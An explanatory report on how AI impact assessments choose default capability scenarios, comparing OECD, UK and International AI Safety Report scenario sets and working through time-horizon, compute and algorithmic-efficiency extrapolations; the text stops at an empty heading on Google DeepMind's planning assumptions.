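# Default high-compute and fast-capability scenarios in AI impact and governance assessments

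## Scenarios, baselines and probabilities

Governments, companies and researchers assess how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment, security, public services and electricity demand. Each assessment needs an assumption about how capable AI systems will be in the years it covers, and that assumption can determine much of the result. For example, analysts will expect few job losses if they assume that AI in 2030 will resemble a competent office assistant, but many if they assume it will be able to do most of what a remote employee does. Analysts who cannot work out their own trajectory for AI capabilities can take one from a published set.

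The published sets of AI scenarios are *unweighted scenarios*, meaning that they have no probabilities attached. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four futures and assigns no probabilities to them. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five and excludes estimates of likelihood from its scope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, found "little expert consensus" on which trajectory is most likely. An analyst who has to produce one set of numbers must still choose a scenario, and the one that analysts use when they have no stated reason to choose another is the *default scenario*. A default can assume a steep rise in computing power or in what AI can do, or it can assume that AI stays roughly as it is. Assuming little change is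 no more cautious if the technology then advances.

### Scenarios, forecasts, projections and worst cases

Climate researchers have worked with scenarios that have no assigned probabilities for longer than AI researchers have, and their definitions carry over well. *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, a glossary from the United Nations' climate panel (IPCC), defines a *scenario* as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a coherent set of assumptions about the main driving forces, and states that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

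A *forecast* is a statement of what someone expects to happen, ideally with a probability. In one pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. Their figure rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. The 18% figure is a *conditional forecast*, which applies only if its assumption holds.

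A *projection* is what a model or trend line yields under a given set of assumptions. For example, if the recent rate of improvement holds, AI systems in 2030 will complete well-defined software tasks that take human engineers several days. Anyone can calculate this without believing that the rate will hold. A projection becomes a forecast only when its author endorses the assumptions, but readers often treat projections as forecasts without that endorsement.

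The *worst case* is the future that would have the most serious consequences, among those an analyst takes seriously. Planners consider it because of the damage it would do, however likely it is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a conflict over Taiwan calls for comprehensive planning even if planners think it unlikely. Which AI future is worst depends on who is planning. It is probably very rapid progress for an agency that worries about losing control of AI systems, but it may be a slowdown in which investment dries up for a utility that has built power stations to serve data centres.

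### Three meanings of "baseline"

A *baseline* is the trajectory against which an assessment measures impacts or policies. Writers use the word in at least three ways.

"Baseline" can mean the continuation of a trend, with progress going on at the pace of recent years, or a world without new policy. The IPCC (2014) called baselines of the second kind "counterfactual constructions", which analysts build to see how high emissions would go without further effort. A no-policy baseline can be very unlikely and still be useful, because its purpose is to isolate the effect of a policy. The meaning of "no policy" also varies. Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2022) note in *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* that climate modellers first used "baseline" for a world with no climate policy at all, but they use it for a world with no policy beyond what already exists. Part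 of the long dispute over RCP8.5, the highest of one family of climate scenarios, stems from that difference.

In the third, administrative use, a baseline is the material that several teams agree to start from so that they can compare their results. It may be a single trajectory or several that contradict one another.

The British scenarios use all three ideas. In the foreword, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, offers the scenarios as a "shared baseline" for departments. They leave out UK government intervention so that officials can test policies against them. The team sorted them by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off relative to current trends.

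The health department's use of the scenario set could mislead readers. Its officials kept the general framework but treated high AI capability "as a baseline assumption rather than a variable", and worked with three of the five scenarios, all of which assume advanced AI. They did this because they wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether it would arrive. But a colleague elsewhere in government who knows the whole set as the shared baseline could read the health study and conclude that the government expects highly capable AI by 2030, although nobody had made that forecast. The health study did not test its plans against the two scenarios in which progress slows, which were still in the shared set.

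### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and time horizon

*Compute* means either the chips and data centres that run AI systems or the number of calculations they perform. Engineers count those calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. *Training compute* is the compute used in training, the process that adjusts a model's millions or billions of internal numbers to fit its data. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025. Estimates of the growth rate range from about fourfold a year, in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), to about fivefold, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

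To turn a growth rate into a level of compute, an analyst must choose a starting year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases by a factor of 125 in three years and about 3,000 in five. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives both multiples as possible growth by 2030.

*Inference compute* is the computation a model uses each time someone runs it. Developers have found that models do better at mathematics, coding and science when they use more of it to work through intermediate steps before answering. So a system can improve after training has ended, and the amount of compute used in training does not reflect the gain.

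*Algorithmic efficiency* rises when better methods reduce the compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of tests. Such gains have the same practical effect as owning more chips, but estimates of their size differ widely. *From AGI to ASI* cites a gain of about sixfold a year for modern models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts an older estimate of threefold a year, which covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first phase of training, with a range of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The higher range measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls, which is not a direct measure of how fast the best models improve. Over four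 years, a threefold annual gain would let a fixed stock of chips do the work of 81 times as many, and a sixfold gain would let it do the work of roughly 1,300 times as many.

Many analysts now measure capability by *time horizon*, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent may finish them in minutes. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

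The *doubling time*, the time a growing quantity takes to double, was about seven months for this measure over the six years to 2025. Recent growth has been much faster. The Government Office for Science puts the 50% horizon at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months. A seven-month doubling time would have produced about a tenfold increase. An analyst who used the long-run trend as a safe central forecast in 2024 would have greatly underestimated the 2026 horizon.

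METR bases this measure on more than a hundred software tasks, which don't involve the incomplete information or coordination with other people common in ordinary work. The best models are also starting to reach the limit of what the tasks can measure. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by an analyst at METR, reports that the results now depend more on statistical choices, and that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. That correction is small compared with a 180-fold rise, but it matters to anyone who quotes the latest figure as exact.

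### Computing power, capability and adoption

A *high-compute* assumption is about how much computing power will exist. A *fast-capability* assumption is about what AI systems will be able to do, and a *fast-adoption* assumption is about how widely people will use those systems and how much they will let the systems do unsupervised. Assessments often proceed as though high compute led automatically to fast capability, and fast capability to fast adoption.

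Compute and capability are linked. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the time horizon as a product of training compute and algorithms, and assume that spending on compute contributes to the discovery of better algorithms. In their model the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so slower growth in compute also slows growth in the time horizon. By construction, the model excludes a runaway in which AI keeps improving its own software without more hardware.

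Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the link between training compute and capability is looser than this. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani, describes METR's review of internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. Its researchers' best guess was that AI was helping with the work. They cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks and that the company might have understated its earlier progress. Still, analysts can no longer assume that modest growth in training compute means modest growth in capability.

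Compute could also grow on schedule while capability lags behind. Hobbs and colleagues stress that *scaling laws*, the observed regularities by which larger training runs yield better models, describe past data and do not guarantee the results of the next run.

"Compute" also refers to more than one quantity. *AI scaling*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, puts growth in total computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year and growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold. The first figure is closer to what an electricity planner needs, while the second is more useful to a labour economist because it bears on how many artificial workers could run at once.

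AI adoption does not depend on capability alone. Two of the British scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, both score 1 out of 5 for capability, but adoption scores 1 in the first and about 3 in the second, and job losses rise from contained to considerable. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally pair higher capability with higher adoption, and that law, culture or restricted access could weaken this link. The speed of adoption also varies by sector. Software developers took up coding assistants widely within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match doctors' accuracy in research often need another three to five years before hospitals use them broadly.

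Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both estimates predate the advances of 2025 and 2026 and may well be too late. The 69-year gap between them is harder to dismiss, because changes in wording within a single definition moved the answers by only 10 to 15 years.

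How much adoption matters depends on the assessment. A study of cyberattacks can consider capability alone, because a single attacker with a capable model can do harm before most firms have installed one. A study of wages also has to consider how widely firms use the models.

### Deep uncertainty and the word "plausible"

Scenario writers usually justify leaving out probabilities by citing *deep uncertainty*, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the models or even the range of outcomes. With ordinary risk, such as house fires, an insurer does not know which houses will burn but has a good idea from past cases how many will. There is no comparable record for AI in 2030, and specialists who look at the same data reach very different conclusions.

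Under these conditions, the usual test for including a scenario is that it be *plausible*. Hobbs and colleagues call all four of their futures plausible because the evidence is insufficient to discount any of them. The test is easy to meet, and a future with a 3% chance can pass it as well as one with a 60% chance. Judgments of plausibility also change over time. Using information up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues considered a plateau at roughly the capabilities of the time plausible. In the British set of June 2026, even the lowest capability score represents systems substantially more capable than those then available.

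Readers who get no probabilities tend to supply their own, often by treating every scenario as equally likely. Srikrishnan and colleagues single out this habit as a problem in climate work. With AI, the results are arbitrary because they depend on how many scenarios each team chose to write. A plateau would get a 25% chance in the OECD set and no chance in the British one, while rapid acceleration would get 25% in the first and 20% in the second. Splitting one scenario into two variants would change all the percentages.

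The British scenarios are hard to assign probabilities to for another reason, which is that they are not meant to be mutually exclusive. The real future is expected to mix elements of several and may pass from one into another. For probabilities to add up to 100%, the outcomes must not overlap. To estimate the likelihood of Take-Off, the fastest scenario in the set, someone would first have to define what counts as Take-Off, for instance by naming a time horizon that AI systems must reach by a given date.

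## How a fast AI trajectory is calculated

To set a time horizon that AI systems must reach by a given date, analysts usually estimate which horizons are achievable by extrapolating from past progress. They choose a measure of AI progress, fit a growth rate to past results, pick an end date and decide whether the rate will hold. Hobbs and colleagues did this for their four OECD scenarios in an annex to their paper, using METR's data on task length. They also drew on a literature review and expert interviews. The annex explains the extrapolation clearly enough for readers to redo it with other numbers.

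### Choosing a measure and fitting a rate

Time horizons have grown by multiplication, so analysts plot the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and draw a straight line through the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. If H₀ is the horizon at the start, D the doubling time in months and t the number of months that pass, then

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

For software tasks, Hobbs and colleagues take the doubling time D to be 7 months. Their evidence ends in October 2025 and their scenarios describe mid-2030, about 56 months later. At that rate, the horizon doubles 56/7 = 8 times, growing by a factor of 2⁸, or 256.

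Projected growth is very different for other kinds of task. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated seven, with observed doubling times ranging from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for autonomous driving. Over the same 56 months, the driving horizon would grow about sevenfold and the science horizon more than five-millionfold. Software tasks tend to be used to represent AI as a whole partly because the data for these other tasks are more limited.

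The success rate matters too, though less. GPT-5 had a horizon of 26 minutes at 80% success and about five times that at 50%. Both horizons double at the same pace, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the trajectory by about 17 months. Hobbs and colleagues give two values for GPT-5's 50% horizon, 217 minutes in the text and 137 in a table. Since 137 minutes is 2 hours 17 minutes, 217 looks like a unit conversion error. The difference equals less than five months of growth, but after eight doublings, 137 minutes becomes about 35,000 and 217 becomes about 56,000. Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at one month, or 43,830 minutes, which lies between the two.

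The starting year of the fit has a larger effect. When METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January on a larger set of tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. If each rate held for four years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 175, 2,300 or 87,000. The fit from 2019 uses more data but includes models such as GPT-2, which developers built in quite different ways from current models. The fit from 2024 reflects current methods but has few data points.

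The choice of tasks also affects the slope. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's old task set and 131 days on the new one. It fell because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR considers the new set an improvement, but says that it probably reflects a slightly different mix of difficulty. Human experts had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR used estimates for the other 26.

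An extrapolation starts from the newest data points, which are also the noisiest. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At a 7-month doubling time, that interval spans 26 months of progress.

An analyst who fits a rate to just two recent models can get almost any result. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* works through a case where the horizon doubles every month after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Seven doublings from 87 hours give 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work. The author calls this unlikely and offers it to show what such a rate would mean.

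### Constant growth, slower growth and acceleration

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish their scenarios by how the horizon's doubling time changes. If progress continues, the doubling time stays at 7 months. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if progress accelerates, each comes 10% faster.

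Let r be the length of each doubling as a share of the previous one, so that r is 1.3 for the slowdown and 0.9 for the acceleration. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

T(n) = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Solving for n gives the number of doublings that fit into t months:

n = ln(1 − (1 − r) × t/D) / ln(r)

With D = 7, r = 0.9 and t = 56, the bracket equals 0.2 and n is about 15.3. The table applies each rule to GPT-5's 26-minute horizon at 80% success. The figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not OECD results.

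| Rule for the doubling time | Doublings in 56 months | Growth factor | Horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more doubling, then a plateau | 1 | 2 | 52 minutes |
| Each doubling takes 30% longer | 4.7 | 25 | 11 hours |
| Constant at 7 months | 8 | 256 | 111 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 15.3 | about 40,000 | about 17,000 hours |

The last row is more than eight years of full-time human work. Hobbs and colleagues would describe it only as "more than a month", because they think the measure stops being a useful guide to capability beyond that point. Their month is a calendar month counted round the clock, about 730 hours, which would take a person working 40 hours a week more than four months.

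In the accelerating formula, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so T(n) approaches D/(1 − r), which here is 7/0.1 = 70 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time. The fortieth would take three or four days and would bring the horizon to more than 50 million years. No AI system could have such a horizon in any meaningful sense, and nobody could measure it. The 70-month limit comes from the rule that each doubling is a fixed percentage shorter than the last, and it would appear whatever the technology was. An analyst can conclude from it that the rule must fail at some earlier date, but cannot tell when.

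Results near that point are very sensitive to small choices. Moving the end date from 56 to 60 months raises the constant-rate result by about half and the accelerating result ninefold. If "10% faster" means 1.1 times the previous speed, each doubling takes 91% as long as the last instead of 90%, and the growth factor over 56 months drops from about 40,000 to about 13,000. Updating the starting rate has an even larger effect. Replacing 7 months with METR's 131 days, while keeping the 10% rule, makes the formula break down after 43 months, in the spring of 2029, before the scenario is supposed to end.

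Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and test others. Their fastest scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration. The formula gives these dates if the target is about 20 doublings above the 2025 level, or a millionfold increase. That is far beyond the one-month limit, so the dates seem to depend on the measure in the range where its users no longer trust it. The ten-year spread still shows how much the forecast depends on a single parameter that nobody has measured.

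Past data can narrow the choice of curve a little. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola (the kind of curve the 10% rule produces), to four measures of capability. It then compared how well each curve predicted results held back from the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributed to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

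That finding supports a faster rate, but not necessarily one that keeps rising. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, has climbed by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. On this index, the rate appears to have risen once and then stayed constant. Constant growth on the index means adding the same number of points each year, while constant growth in time horizons means multiplying by the same factor each year, so an analyst who switches between them has to say which kind is meant.

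### Multiplying compute by efficiency

The same arithmetic applies to computing power. On its dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over four years, those rates multiply training compute by 256 at the low end, 625 in the middle and about 1,300 at the high end. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 625 times that is about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

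Most of the fivefold growth comes from spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, which together give 5.2-fold growth. Epoch AI estimates that developers have also lengthened their training runs about 1.4-fold a year. If they stopped doing so and changed nothing else, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold.

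The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock has grown at a similar pace. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the stock 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips doubles every year. Starting from 2%, the largest run would need the entire stock in less than six years. The leading companies can grow faster than the stock for a while by taking a larger share of it, as Epoch AI says Anthropic and OpenAI have been doing, but after that their growth depends on how many chips the industry makes. An analyst who projects fivefold annual growth to 2035 therefore assumes, explicitly or not, that chip production will grow much faster.

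*Effective compute* combines the hardware with the methods. It is the amount of compute that developers would have needed to get the same result with the methods of some earlier year:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so their annual growth factors multiply too. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold. Estimates of the annual efficiency gain range from threefold to 60-fold, and the differences compound each year.

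| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute per year, with training compute growing fivefold | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold | about 51,000-fold |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 810,000-fold |
| 16-fold | 80-fold | about 41 million-fold |
| 60-fold | 300-fold | about 8 billion-fold |

These figures are also illustrative. The uncertainty in training compute changes the four-year result by a factor of about five, while the uncertainty in efficiency changes it by a factor of 160,000. An assessment may therefore label a trajectory "high-compute" even though most of its projected growth comes from an efficiency figure given in a footnote.

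The efficiency figure is also harder to observe. Epoch AI estimates it from the trend in capability scores and data on how much compute developers used to train each model. It calculates statistically how much of the improvement the extra compute explains, and attributes the rest to better software. Errors in the compute data therefore directly affect the efficiency estimate. Suppose a year's progress was equivalent to a 30-fold rise in effective compute. An analyst who believes training compute grew fivefold will infer a sixfold gain in efficiency, but if training compute only doubled, the true gain was 15-fold.

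Multiplying the two rates also treats them as independent, which they are not entirely, because some methods help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design that saves about 10% in a small training run might make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If training runs stopped growing, part of the measured efficiency gain would disappear. Davidson expects this effect to be small, guessing that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for scale to change much. The companies have not published the data needed to check this.

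### When compute and capability come apart

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. He said public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

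The statement covers only "most" models, so it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. The total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers, so omitting that stage does not explain the low figure. Grok 4 took at least five times as much compute as most of the 2026 Claude models. If compute grows fivefold a year, an analyst who used Grok 4's figure as the starting level for all leading developers would place a typical Claude model at least a year too far along the compute curve, and would then have to explain why it performed so well for its actual size.

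Kaplan also compared capability with *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers usually lower the loss by using more compute or better methods. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Reinforcement learning had raised the scores of o1 and o3 without changing the loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so ranking these models by pretraining loss alone would have wrongly put it ahead of o1 and o3.

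Pretraining still matters a great deal. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once their loss reached about 0.76. He attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's pretraining during 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. The Anthropic and OpenAI accounts are compatible. A company can spend heavily on compute without doing one enormous training run, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas.

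That use of compute is at the centre of a dispute about the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. METR's estimate, 1.9 times the earlier rate, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR attributed most of the change to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers get more done with AI has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which

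software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling labour alone, whether human or AI, makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling both labour and research compute makes it twice as fast. Once Tadepalli allows for growth in research compute, AI's share of the speed-up falls from METR's 80% to less than half. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have little to check either figure against.

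If Tadepalli is right, fast capability growth with modest training runs may still require a great many chips. Electricity planners can't infer low demand from Kaplan's figure, because it covers single training runs and excludes the experiments behind them and the later use of the models.

The figure matters more directly to regulators, because some laws cover models based on their training compute. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, says that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss highly capable models, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic had accepted that threshold as a starting point when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take 10²⁵ about 15 months later.

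## Which trajectories official reports and AI companies start from

Analysts who don't want to fit a curve can start from scenarios someone else has built. They then adopt the builders' choices, including how little progress the slowest scenario allows and whether the builders selected scenarios for likelihood or for variety.

### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics for their scenarios, and an OECD expert group then reviewed the drafts. The working paper does not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries, but the OECD presents it on its website as "a baseline for analysing future developments".

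All four scenarios describe 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up and need detailed prompting and checking. If progress slows, they are useful assistants for well-defined tasks of hours or days. If progress continues, they can do many professional tasks on a computer that take a person a month, while people set the direction. If progress accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own, though robots still mostly lag behind humans.

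Each description has a profile of scores from 1 to 5 on nine scales, from language to robotics. Hobbs and colleagues add eight further futures by varying these profiles. The most extreme, superintelligence, scores above 5 on seven of the nine scales, so they consider levels beyond the top of the scale plausible. They also leave the timing open, so progress could, for example, be rapid until 2027 and then stop.

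The interviews contain a rough forecast that the scenario set leaves out. Hobbs and colleagues asked the specialists what peak performance they expected AI to reach by 2030, and the answers matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, including a halt for some and superintelligence for some, while others doubted that AI would match humans even within decades. An analyst who gives each of the four scenarios a 25% chance therefore puts half the probability on outcomes that the specialists considered possible but did not expect. However, the sample was only nine people, chosen for their technical knowledge, who had little confidence in their own predictions, which is too few to settle how likely each scenario is.

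The two middle scenarios are also less moderate than their position suggests. The OECD's rules for the doubling time give them time horizons of about 11 and 111 hours at 80% success, and the higher figure requires exponential growth to continue for almost five more years. "Progress continues" describes a fast-capability future, even though it may sound like a neutral choice.

Of the scenarios, the stall scenario fits later evidence least well. It assumes that capability stays near its October 2025 level, with room for one more doubling of the time horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 3.5 hours on METR's newer task set, so one more doubling would give about 7 hours. METR's estimate for February 2026, when the paper came out, was 12 hours. That estimate is noisy, but later achievements leave little doubt that AI has moved past the plateau. *From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind,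 lists several, including a proof by OpenAI's systems that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. AI systems also translated a codebase of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. Progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

### How the International AI Safety Report uses them

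The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces the four scenarios in its section on capabilities by 2030. For each, it describes events that could lead there and gives a historical analogue. A stall would resemble the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. A slowdown would resemble the discovery of antibiotics, which became rarer after the 1960s because researchers had already found the easy ones. Continued progress would resemble Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years over five decades. Acceleration would resemble DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

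These analogues make the scenarios easier to picture, but they are little help in choosing between them. A plot of aircraft speeds made in 1960 would have shown thirty years of gains but not the practical limits ahead. Evidence about the constraints on AI is more useful. According to the report, chips and electricity are unlikely to stop the growth of the largest training runs before 2030, but it is uncertain whether investment will continue. Leading training runs cost about $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If revenue disappoints, companies could cut their spending long before they reach a physical limit, so the chance of a stall depends at least as much on finance as on engineering.

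The report describes all four scenarios, but the figures in its summary of key findings mostly extend existing trends. The summary gives the growth in training compute that is feasible by 2030 and the length of task that AI could complete if progress continued at its current rate. These figures are properly worded as conditional, but the summary has no matching figures for a slowdown or an acceleration, so people who read only the summary see numbers for just one of the four scenarios.

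The report calls contingency planning across several scenarios essential and does not recommend planning around that scenario. It warns policymakers against both underestimating new capabilities and overreacting to technical advances that may not lead to practical uses. It applies the same reasoning to adoption, since policies may come too early if they are written for rapid deployment or be too weak if they assume slow deployment.

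### The British scenarios in 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science used a more mechanical method for *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the first edition of the British set. The team started with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. It then defined two extreme outcomes for 2030 for each of the five, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted to narrow these to five.

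The vote was meant to find scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", so it does not show which ones the experts thought likely. The team also deliberately excluded any largely benign future, because the scenarios leave out UK government action and most of the experts it spoke to thought a good outcome would need policy intervention. All five futures are troubled because of this choice, so they do not show that the government expected AI to go badly.

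In that edition's lowest scenario, AI Disappoints, the AI systems of 2030 struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close human oversight, and investors have turned to fusion energy and quantum computing. The team developed the scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, but the government did not publish them until April 2025. By 2026, the capabilities described in AI Disappoints were already out of date. The Government Office for Science writes in its second edition that AI systems "already operate with high autonomy" and surpass experts in certain fields.

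For the second edition, the office treated job losses and adoption as separate uncertainties, which raised the total to six. The original procedure would then have started from 64 combinations. The office instead kept its five-scenario framework, replaced one scenario and rewrote the other four.

| First edition | Second edition | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Capability still rises substantially; adoption score falls from 2 to 1 |
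| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability score falls from 3 to 1; more attention to the benefits of open models |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Augmented Growth | A new scenario with an economic boom and safer systems; the old themes move to Take-Off |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption score rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety score falls from 4 to 1, global cooperation from 2 to 1 |

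Augmented Growth partly corrects the earlier tilt towards bad outcomes. The office says it added the scenario to balance risks and opportunities.

The capability scores in the two editions are not comparable because the scale changed. In the first edition, the low end stood for gradual improvement and for systems that only respond to requests under human oversight. In the second, even a score of 1 represents AI well above the level of 2026. The new Open Frontier scenario probably describes better AI than the old one did, even though its score fell from 3 to 1. In the new scenario, AI systems outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity and write nearly all code.

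Both slow British scenarios assume much more progress than the OECD's slowest scenario. Progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI works about as well as a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks. In some technical fields, it completes work that would take an experienced person days. This is close to the OECD's second scenario, in which progress slows, but goes further in technical fields. An official who switches from the OECD set to the British one therefore no longer has a plateau scenario to consider, even though both sets appear to run from slow to fast.

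The trend in time horizons gives a rough check on this floor. If the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 117 hours at the start of 2028, or nearly three working weeks. At 80% success, where horizons have been about a fifth as long, it would be about 23 hours, or three working days. The British description of tasks that take "days" fits the 80% figure much better, so it makes sense if it refers to fairly reliable systems.

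There are good reasons for the higher floor. AI had improved a great deal between the two editions, and the office argues that firms would find new ways to use existing systems even if models improved slowly. But a plateau was still possible in June 2026, and a financial crash or a conflict that cut off the chip supply could have caused one. Both slow scenarios include a market correction in 2028, and in Open Frontier conflict also disrupts supply chains. The office chose to have these shocks arrive after two more years of gains, and to have them slow progress rather than stop it.

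That choice involves a judgment about likelihood, although the office puts likelihood outside the scope of its work. One of its key findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and it explains the change from AI Disappoints to Slow Burn by saying that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". Progress since June 2026 has supported that view. A stated probability would have shown how confident the office was.

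The OECD paper, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the British set agree on much, but they should not count as three independent confirmations. The nine specialists interviewed for the OECD paper include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Jonas Sandbrink, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped produce the second British edition. Hamish Hobbs, who co-wrote the OECD paper, advised on or reviewed that edition as an outside expert. All three documents also rely on METR's finding that time horizons doubled about every seven months, so if that measure misrepresents progress, all three will be skewed in the same direction.

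### Google DeepMind's planning assumptions

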